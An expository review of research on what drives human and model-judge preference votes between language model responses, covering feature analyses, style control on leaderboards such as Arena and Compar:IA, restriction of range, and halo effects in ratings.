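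The first two steps identify how the paired responses differ, without using the votes. Movva and colleagues call these differences *measurable* preferences. Votes could reveal a preference only on these qualities. The third step identifies *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict which response wins.

The researchers analyzed seven datasets. Four were votes from Arena, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, PRISM, and Community Alignment, in which a single model wrote the responses to reflect diverse values. The fifth used upvotes on Reddit comments as a proxy for preferences. The last two were PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the mixture of data used to train the model Tulu 3.

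To see how much the features explained, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model fitted to the same votes. They scored both by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across the paper's five main datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

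Those percentages are shares of what the reward model could predict, and it failed to predict many of the votes. On Arena, it scored only 0.716, and the features recovered 93% of its improvement. On Anthropic's data, they recovered 30%. Movva and colleagues' method describes the responses without reference to the question, so they suggest that such gaps may come partly from qualities that depend on the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct.

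Annotators' written explanations of their choices also give the features some support. A language model compared the features with these explanations for 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, and at least one active feature matched in 60.4% of cases. But four random inactive features produced a match in 33.3% of cases, so the standard for a match was fairly loose.

### Refusals, and what an association can show

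Refusals had the largest effect on Arena, where a response that refused the user's request had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower. But in Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets would be training on conflicting signals.

The contrast could arise even if Anthropic's workers and Arena's voters hold the same values. Some of Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful response, while Arena's voters pick the response they prefer. A voter who types a forbidden request to see what happens may also be disappointed by a refusal.

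Movva and colleagues confirmed that the strongest examples of the Arena feature were proper refusals of toxic requests, and that the competing response often contained unsafe content. But the feature's short description may be too narrow. The feature was active in 16% of pairs, while a separate check with a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so it may also pick up other unhelpful replies. A second Arena preference, against responses that avoid sexual content, remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

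They then tested how these votes affect a reward model. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, a model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised the score to 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the test, which includes math and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

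The same change moved 16 of 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new ranking may be a better guide to which model is safe to use, but it no longer measures what voters chose, because the researchers replaced the voters' judgment about refusals with their own.

The relabeling experiment shows that changing the votes changes the reward model. It doesn't show why people voted as they did, and Movva and colleagues state that their features may not *cause* anyone's choice. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, probably because the annotators were rejecting digressions. When the researchers read the examples, sustainability had little to do with what the prompts had asked. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely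 explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left.

A reward model trained on those votes could still learn to give environmental advice low scores, even for a user who asks for it, because it can learn from a feature that predicts people's choices without causing them.

### Agreeing on the description but not the winner

In the example with two raters, the disagreement came entirely from the weights. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often that happens, mainly among language models acting as raters. The study gave 21 model judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate questions, the response with more of each of 87 attributes, including conciseness, humor and factual accuracy. The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each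 order.

In the main analysis of 19 judges, pairs of judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, which Cao and colleagues call "hidden consensus." This figure includes only the roughly 22% of comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. When the researchers used just the first answer to each attribute question, agreement fell to 69.5%.

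The filter removed unstable answers about attributes, which made those judgments look steadier. The overall verdicts had no matching correction because the judges gave them only once. When the researchers compared single answers of both kinds on the same pairs, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7%. The evidence for hidden consensus therefore depends on considering only differences that both judges could identify reliably.

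The evidence that judges use different weights is stronger. Cao and colleagues fitted the equation to each judge's choices and found that a judge's weights were much the same in separate halves of the data (reliability of 0.911 to 0.986). Between judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.609. Because a judge who likes a response might then rate it favorably on everything (a halo effect), they also repeated the analysis with the majority view of all 19 judges in place of each judge's own description. The weights still differed, with an average correlation of 0.575, and the equation predicted the judges' choices almost as well as before (82.0% against 82.2%).

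Different weights don't explain all the disputes, however. Across all 21 judges, those who chose different winners agreed 92.5% of the time on which response was wordier, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Final-answer correctness also had the second-largest average weight of the 87 attributes. Many disagreements between model judges may therefore be about which answer is right, and changing the weights can't resolve that.

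Cao and colleagues also ran a small study with people. Seven raters judged 23 pairs of responses and answered two or three attribute questions about each pair. On the 21 pairs selected because models had disagreed, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time (204 of 354 comparisons) and on the attributes 92.8% of the time (942 of 1,015).

One pair of responses addressed whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or a lifting bowl. The first said the lifting bowl was sturdier. The second recommended the tilting head and told a story about getting buttercream on one's wrist. All seven raters found the first more concise and the second more vivid and better at storytelling, but three preferred the first, three preferred the second and one chose neither.

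Much of the gap between 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% agreement on attributes comes from the study's design. The researchers looked for pairs with disputed winners, which made low agreement on the winner likely. They also selected attributes that would make the differences between responses easy to inspect, which probably raised agreement on attributes. The pattern reversed in the two undisputed pairs, where agreement was unanimous on the winner and 84.7% on attributes. Raters also gave their overall verdict first, which could have influenced their later answers.

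The study shows that people can describe two responses the same way and still choose different ones. It can't establish how common this is, and 23 pairs are too few to estimate anyone's weights reliably. The low agreement on correctness comes from the model judges, so it isn't direct evidence of how well people agree on which answer is right.

Movva and colleagues have better evidence that people weight features differently, because many annotators in Community Alignment judged enough conversations to analyze individually. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% leaned toward paragraphs, and annotators differed more on this feature than on any other. Adjusting only the weight on this feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by about 1% at most.

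Even a long list of attributes leaves many human votes unexplained. Cao and colleagues used part of the Arena data to find the attribute weights that best predicted voters' choices, then tested those weights on votes they had held back. Applied to the attribute judgments of the best-performing model judge, the weights correctly predicted 67.2% of the held-back votes.

### Qualities that hardly vary

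An analyst can estimate a weight only for a quality that differs between the responses. If both responses in every pair express secular values, to use an example from Movva and colleagues, an analyst can't tell from the votes whether raters prefer secular or traditional ones. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. The coffee study has a version of this problem because it used water only between 87 and 93 °C. Its finding that brewing temperature hardly mattered applies to that range, not to coffee brewed with cold water.

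The way developers generate responses determines how those responses differ. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they discussed the topic at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to reflect diverse values. Those responses were more consistent in style and differed in substance, for example in whether they raised social justice or offered practical steps. The same people would therefore reveal different preferences if they voted on both datasets.

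A quality that rarely differs between responses can also look less important than it is. Suppose raters give correctness a weight of 2 and formatting a weight of 0.5. Out of 1,000 pairs, 20 differ by one unit in correctness, 500 differ by one unit in formatting, and none differ in both.

| | Correctness | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in which it differs | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of choosing the better response on this attribute | 88% | 62% |
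| Extra votes predicted, compared with guessing | about 8 | about 61 |
| Weight after standardizing | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Formatting predicts far more votes than correctness does, although these raters care four times as much about correctness. Analysts often standardize attributes to have the same spread, as Movva and colleagues did when ranking theirs. In this example, standardizing also gives formatting a larger weight than correctness.

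The data from Cao and colleagues contain a similar case. When a model judge could tell which response better obeyed the limits in a prompt, such as a maximum number of words, that response typically won 78.4% of the time. Wordier responses won only 58.7% of the time. But the judges could reliably tell which response obeyed limits better in only 16% of pairs, compared with 65% for wordiness, so always choosing the wordier response would predict slightly more winners overall than choosing the one that better obeyed the limits. Benchmarks or AI raters, instead of human votes, determined some of the winners, so the figures illustrate the statistical point better than they measure human taste.

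Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those votes and embeddings probably don't capture it. This restriction of range explains why correctness is missing from their list of strong preferences, so its absence isn't evidence that raters ignore errors.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of question that Movva and colleagues left out. They used language models to score answers on 12 attributes, covering 1,367 math and logic questions from Arena and 80 questions from MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of the votes. But an answer counted as plausible if it sounded right, even if it was wrong, so the result doesn't show that voters checked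 the math. The comparisons also involved older models, including GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude, whose answers probably differed in correctness more often than those of current models do.

What people say they care about can differ from what their votes reveal, even when they are being honest. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users about how they judge models for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Correctness was the most common criterion, chosen by 92%, followed by clarity at 59% and fit with their own work at 41%. If a user who values correctness asks two strong models how many days there are from February 20 to March 5, 2028, both may correctly answer 14. The vote will then depend on something else, such as the layout or the length of the explanation, even if the user would have rejected either answer for being a day off.

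## Length, formatting, tone and fluency

Leaderboard operators estimate how much length and layout contribute to wins and publish rankings that adjust for them. They call this style control.

### How style control works

An analyst starts from the Bradley–Terry model and adds the differences in style between the two responses:

`P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + g·z)`

As before, s is a model's score. The vector z lists the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and g gives a weight for each difference. The analyst finds the scores and weights that together best fit all the votes, then ranks the models by s alone. This ranking estimates how the models would compare if every pair of responses matched in length and formatting.

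*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method there. The method divides each difference between two responses by their combined total, (A − B) / (A + B). A gap of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, therefore counts as 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500. LMSYS then standardizes these values, so each weight describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

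Suppose model A wins 58% of its votes against model B, and its responses are always one standard deviation longer but otherwise similar in style. That win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.323. If the weight on length, estimated from all the site's votes, is 0.249, then subtracting it leaves a gap of 0.074, and A's win rate after style control is about 52%.

The method adapts an earlier one for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the winners. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) proposed a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's.

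### What Arena found

LMSYS fitted the equation with and without length. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone.

| Feature | 2024, length and formatting | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
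| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |

Length has by far the largest weight. Between two models with equal scores, a response that was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, while a response with one standard deviation more lists would win just under 51% of the time. The weight on lists more than triples when length is left out, because longer responses tend to contain more lists and the number of lists then partly stands in for length.

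The adjustment changed some ranks a lot. These are the overall ranks that LMSYS reported for five models:

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had ranked level with much larger ones but dropped after the adjustments. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both adjustments it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

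For the 2025 extension, a language model sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The weights ran from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one. Tone looks more important in the raw win rates, where very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, but those rates don't adjust for which models wrote the responses, and a model with a more positive tone may also be a better one. An assertive tone might also create a halo effect by making a response seem more accurate.

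Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, so users' requests can determine which tone wins. After the adjustment, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customized that version of Llama for human preference, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduces.

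Arena still uses style control, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records two further adjustments from May 2026 for comparisons that the site now inserts into ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to favor the response on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the same company's model wrote the earlier replies. The search leaderboard has defaulted to the plain Bradley–Terry model since August 2025, because Arena noticed that style has different effects there. *Search Arena* (2026) found, for example, that the number of citations influences which search answer people prefer.

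### Whether length still matters most

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes the style weights as fairly stable over time. Formatting has a larger role in newer data from other sites. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but the fitted weights on lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) were larger than the weight on length (0.17). With so few votes, the exact order of these weights may not be reliable.

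A much larger dataset comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 127,092 decisive votes on French conversations with 116 models. They counted only the text visible to voters when they voted, and added measures of readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length. Between evenly matched models, 11% higher odds would mean winning about 52.6% of the time.

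Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw differences between responses, while LMSYS used relative differences, so the weights are not comparable. The results therefore don't show that French voters care less about length than Arena's voters do. The weights also depend on which other variables are in the equation. The figure for bold text was 20.4% with formatting alone and fell to 11.0% once length and language were included.

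Liu (2026) used 98,000 Arena votes to test whether style matters more when the models are equally good. When the two models had similar win rates, the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Style predicted those votes only a little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.585), so Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models is too strong. Liu also matched the models by win rate, which already includes any votes they won through style.

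### Voters in the middle of a conversation

People who visit a website to compare models may be more easily impressed by a long, neat answer than people trying to get something done. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes from people already using Scale's chat application. The application occasionally offers a user two responses to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from another model selected at random, with both names hidden. Users can skip the comparison before they see either response. If they vote, the conversation continues from the winning response.

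The preference for longer responses appears there too. The left-hand response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures are not adjusted for any difference in quality between models that write long responses and those that write short ones.

Scale's style control adjusts for length, the number of formatting elements and loading time. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale had used o3's default responses, which often had no formatting, so part of its low rank came from missing formatting that a one-line instruction might have fixed.

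Users also tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, but the slower model may also have given a better answer in ways the equation doesn't measure. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. If the extra time improved the model's answers, the adjustment penalized it for taking that time.

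The French votes suggest that some features matter less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. For length, the increase fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People chose whether to continue, so those who sent several messages may have had different needs from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore don't conclude that a longer conversation makes people ignore formatting.

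### Why fluency separates strong models less

Responses used to differ more visibly in fluency, meaning grammatical and natural wording. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji tested the influence of fluency by asking people and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes, according to a summary of the result in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

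That result is evidence that polish can outweigh accuracy, but the comparison involving grammar differs from the one involving length. Correcting grammar usually leaves the information unchanged, so someone who prefers a polished but false answer has put wording ahead of truth or missed the error. A very short answer, however, may leave out something the reader needs, so a longer answer with one mistake could still be more useful.

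Strong models now rarely make grammatical mistakes in widely used languages, so their fluency varies little. This restriction of range can hide how much fluency matters, as it can with correctness. This explanation is inferred from how models now write, not from a study that tracked the effect of fluency over time.

In the French data, two of three readability formulas had no significant association with votes, and the third was associated with only 3.4% higher odds of winning. But these formulas mostly count letters, syllables and words, so they can miss awkward phrasing. Wording still seems to matter, since responses with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, the steadiest association in the study apart from bold text. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect more specific content, because technical terms and names add different words.

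### Is style a bias or part of quality?

Scale presents style control as a way to make rankings reflect "underlying capabilities rather than superficial presentation," which treats length and formatting as biases in the vote. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) supports this view with evidence from responses to clinical cases. The preferred responses were systematically longer, but preference scores were negatively associated with the qualities that mattered most for safety. A leaderboard built on those preferences would reward long answers that might put patients at risk.

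The opposing view is that detail and structure often help the reader. Someone who wants to learn how to count days across months needs the steps, and a numbered list makes them easier to follow. If better models write such answers more often, style control underestimates their quality.

People's requests give this view some support. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length carried more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature, although the study's survey had not mentioned it. Participants who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight. In their comments, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. At least part of the effect therefore seems to be a preference that people can express and that varies from person to person.

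In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu and colleagues (2024) split a win rate into "desirability," which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass," the amount of information in a response, which usually grows with length. They studied language models as judges, but the distinction also applies to people. Style control treats a longer response the same way whether the extra text explains a leap year or repeats what the response already said.

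Adjusting leaderboards for style did not make them agree better with tests of capability in two studies, as it should have if style were only contamination. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. On the broadest, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though each drop was small enough to be chance. *RSI Arena* reports a correlation of 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

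So there is little evidence that style control makes a ranking a better measure of capability. It may still correct some models' positions. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, but the main benchmark comparison included neither model, so it didn't test these changes. A benchmark also can't show whether people found an answer clear, which supporters of the raw ranking count as part of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

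### Why observed votes cannot settle it

Suppose voters put a weight of a on length itself and b on information, and each extra unit of length comes with k units of information. A regression that includes length but not information will then estimate the weight on length as roughly:

`a + b × k`

If voters like length for its own sake and ignore information, a might be 0.25 and b zero, which gives an estimate of 0.25. If they care only about information, a is zero, and with b and k both at 0.5 the estimate is again 0.25. Style control would make the same adjustment in both cases, removing a bias in the first and real quality in the second. More votes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

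Including each model's score in the equation solves only part of this problem. In the French data, bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning before the researchers accounted for which model wrote each response, and 11.0% afterward, so much of the raw association came from better-liked models using more bold text. But a single model may also use more bold text when it has more to say, in which case the remaining 11.0% still mixes the effect of the formatting with the effect of the content. LMSYS gave a similar warning about reasoning questions, where working step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

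*JudgmentBench* came closer to an experiment. It prompted a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better ones tended to be longer. For 300 further comparisons, it regenerated the lower-quality document to be longer than the better one and asked lawyers to judge the pairs. It estimates that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document in the original comparisons. This assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it.

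On that assumption, any share above half means the lawyers on average favored the lower-quality document once it was longer. But the longer documents also differed in content, and some may have covered points that the shorter ones left out. The researchers don't call the result a length bias, since good legal work may need the extra space.

A cleaner test would rewrite one response so that only one thing changes:

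| First version | Second version | What a preference for the second would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The same words with headers, lists and bold text | Formatting affects the choice |
| A short answer | The same information in more words | Length affects the choice without adding information |
| A padded answer | An equally long answer with more relevant information | Information affects the choice at a fixed length |

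For *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues made pairs like those in the first row by taking responses that contained a feature such as bold text and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emoji 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%. Because the content was identical, the formatting must have caused these preferences.

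Language models made all of those judgments, however, and people may judge differently. In the votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, both GPT-4 and people more often chose responses with bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger, and only GPT-4 clearly favored emoji. In the human data, which came from ordinary Arena votes, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the others. That difference could be due to better content just as easily as better formatting.

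Training can magnify a slight preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues added pairs of responses to a reward model's training data, and the formatted response won in every added pair. When these pairs made up about 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and in a separate test its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Language models that they trained with biased reward models then used more bold text and lists. Developers therefore have reason to find out why people prefer formatted responses before training on their votes.

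Experiments in which people compare rewritten answers could establish whether formatting changes their choices, but not whether those choices are mistaken. Suppose raters see the correct answer to the February question as a plain paragraph and as a numbered list with the same words, and most prefer the list. They may like how it looks, or it may help them follow the calculation. To find out, a researcher could give each version to different people and measure how quickly and accurately they then work out a similar date.

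## Halo effects between one quality and another

If a numbered list makes people like an answer more, it may also make them rate the answer as more accurate, even when the words are the same. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one attribute influences the rating of another. Researchers often ask raters about several attributes to find out why they chose a response, but because of halo effects, those ratings may partly reflect the raters' overall preference instead of the reasons for it.

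### Three ways one judgment can affect another

Suppose a rater gives response B, the neatly formatted answer with the wrong number of days, a high score for correctness. The rater may just have missed the error, but something else could also have raised the score:

- **Overall impression:** The rater liked the response as a whole and assumed that its arithmetic was right.
- **Another attribute:** The table looked like careful work, so the rater trusted the total.
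- **Dumping:** The rater wanted to give credit for the layout, and correctness was the only scale on the form.

Dumping can produce the same score as a halo effect without changing what the rater believes. The rater may know that the layout has nothing to do with the total but have nowhere else to record a reaction to the layout.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. According to CiteOriginal, a reference site, he described raters as "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities." An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

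Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that a correlation between ratings of two qualities can't show that one judgment influenced the other. People with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. A rater might also happen to like personalities and looks that tend to occur together. In their example, a football player likes hearty men and finds brawny men handsome, while a drama student prefers witty men and a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will be correlated, even though neither judgment affected the other.

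To test for an influence, they showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with an accent. Half saw him act warm and respectful toward students, and half saw him act cold and distrustful. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, but very few of the second group did.

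The instructor might have smiled more when he was acting warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the recordings without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. A silent recording can't show whether his accent changed, so the evidence about the accent is weaker.

Most students denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So asking raters to explain their choices, as several preference datasets do, is unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

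Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay more highly when they thought an attractive woman had written it, particularly if the essay was poor.

Marketing researchers have met the same problem. Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann's *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* describes a dispute over whether advertisements had misled people into thinking Wonder Bread was more nutritious than other white breads. The bakery argued that people believed this because they liked the brand in general. The review suggests that halo effects may be larger when raters don't know a product well or an attribute is ambiguous, though it warns that studies disagree. If so, judgments of correctness could be especially vulnerable when raters can't easily check an answer, because they have little except their general impression to go on.

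### Dumping on the only scale available

Sensory scientists have tested dumping by changing the rating scales but not the product. Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, asked panelists to rate drinks repeatedly over 90 seconds. One drink contained a sweetener and an aromatic flavoring, and another contained only the sweetener. Panelists rated the flavored drink as sweeter, and the increase was largest when sweetness was the only scale and smaller when they could also rate flavor.

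The missing scale therefore accounted for part of the increase. The rest could be a halo effect, or the aroma could really have made the drink taste sweeter.

Panelists who had used both the sweetness and flavor scales in an earlier session still gave inflated ratings when they had only the sweetness scale. Knowing that sweetness and flavor were separate qualities apparently did not stop dumping. Adding the flavor scale could also distort ratings. In one experiment, panelists rated plain sucrose as less sweet when they also had a flavor scale, perhaps because they recorded some of the sweetness as flavor.

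In a later experiment on sound, listeners rated clarity either alone or together with warmth, fullness and brightness. The middle half of the clarity ratings covered a range up to 20% wider when listeners rated clarity alone. One explanation is that, without the other scales, some listeners counted brightness as clarity while others counted warmth. If so, dumping doesn't always push ratings in one direction, and it can look like ordinary disagreement between raters.

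### Assertive answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for these effects in ratings of language models. They gathered 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four models, plus the reference texts for the same tasks. One group of paid workers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the texts for ten types of error:

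- harmful content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant content
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality scores. Refusals had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects, and four types that rarely occurred had no detectable effect. These estimates cover only the errors that workers marked. The small effect of factual errors could mean that people cared little about them, or that both groups often failed to find them.

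As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The instructions had told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

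Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression made workers more inclined to report other errors. Dumping (recording a complaint under the wrong question because no question covers it) is a less likely explanation because the form asked about relevance separately. But some workers may have misunderstood the accuracy question and marked a true statement as wrong because it didn't answer the prompt.

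In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the models to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 responses, including those to the unaltered prompts. One group of workers rated quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because a change of tone can also change the number of mistakes, the three authors checked up to 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

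| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to workers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures exclude responses that workers had marked as refusals. Workers reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, while the authors found errors only half as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may explain their lower error rate. The experiment is evidence that tone influences judgments of accuracy, but the instructions changed more than the tone of the responses.

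The authors' samples were also small, with 12 errors in 59 responses with no added instruction, 6 in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the differences between those rates could be partly due to chance. Samples that small couldn't produce the workers' percentages, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same responses. But sampling is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

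A larger concern is that the authors, who designed the experiment, also served as the experts. They acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Someone who expects assertive answers to hide errors may check those answers more carefully. Independent experts who didn't know the hypothesis would provide a stronger test.

Across the responses, ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. Different people gave the two ratings, so the correlation can't come from one worker's impression influencing both. Assertiveness may have made responses seem better, good responses may have seemed more assertive, or the better responses may really have been more assertive. The question also covered more than assertiveness. It asked workers how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and people may find a response persuasive because it is good.

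The hidden instructions also made tone vary more than it normally would. The cautious responses received the lowest quality ratings, and including such an extreme group can strengthen a correlation.

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and the largest had 52 billion parameters. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways. The error rates and correlations from these experiments are best read as results about older models, but the mismatched responses are still a useful way to test raters of newer models.

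### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) avoids the problem of changed content by varying only the labels on the texts. Participants compared human-written and AI-written passages and chose the better match for a literary style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels.

Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI. The texts were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference. For AI models doing the same task, the difference was 34.3 points. The study builds on Hosking and colleagues' work, but it tested beliefs about authorship instead of tone. The result also supports Arena's practice of hiding the models' names until people have voted.

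Language models used as raters can also be swayed by other irrelevant cues. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted the language models' annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. Replacing human raters with AI raters therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgments of separate attributes.

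In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They preferred the revised versions most strongly for clarity and excitement, but also slightly for authenticity, which the prompts hadn't asked the model to improve. Readers may have judged the revised texts more authentic because they were clearer, or the revisions may have made the texts seem more authentic independently of their clarity.

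*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model changed how plausible people thought an answer was. This need not be a halo effect, because an argument, unlike a confident tone, can give a reader a good reason to reconsider.

### When helpfulness and correctness rise together

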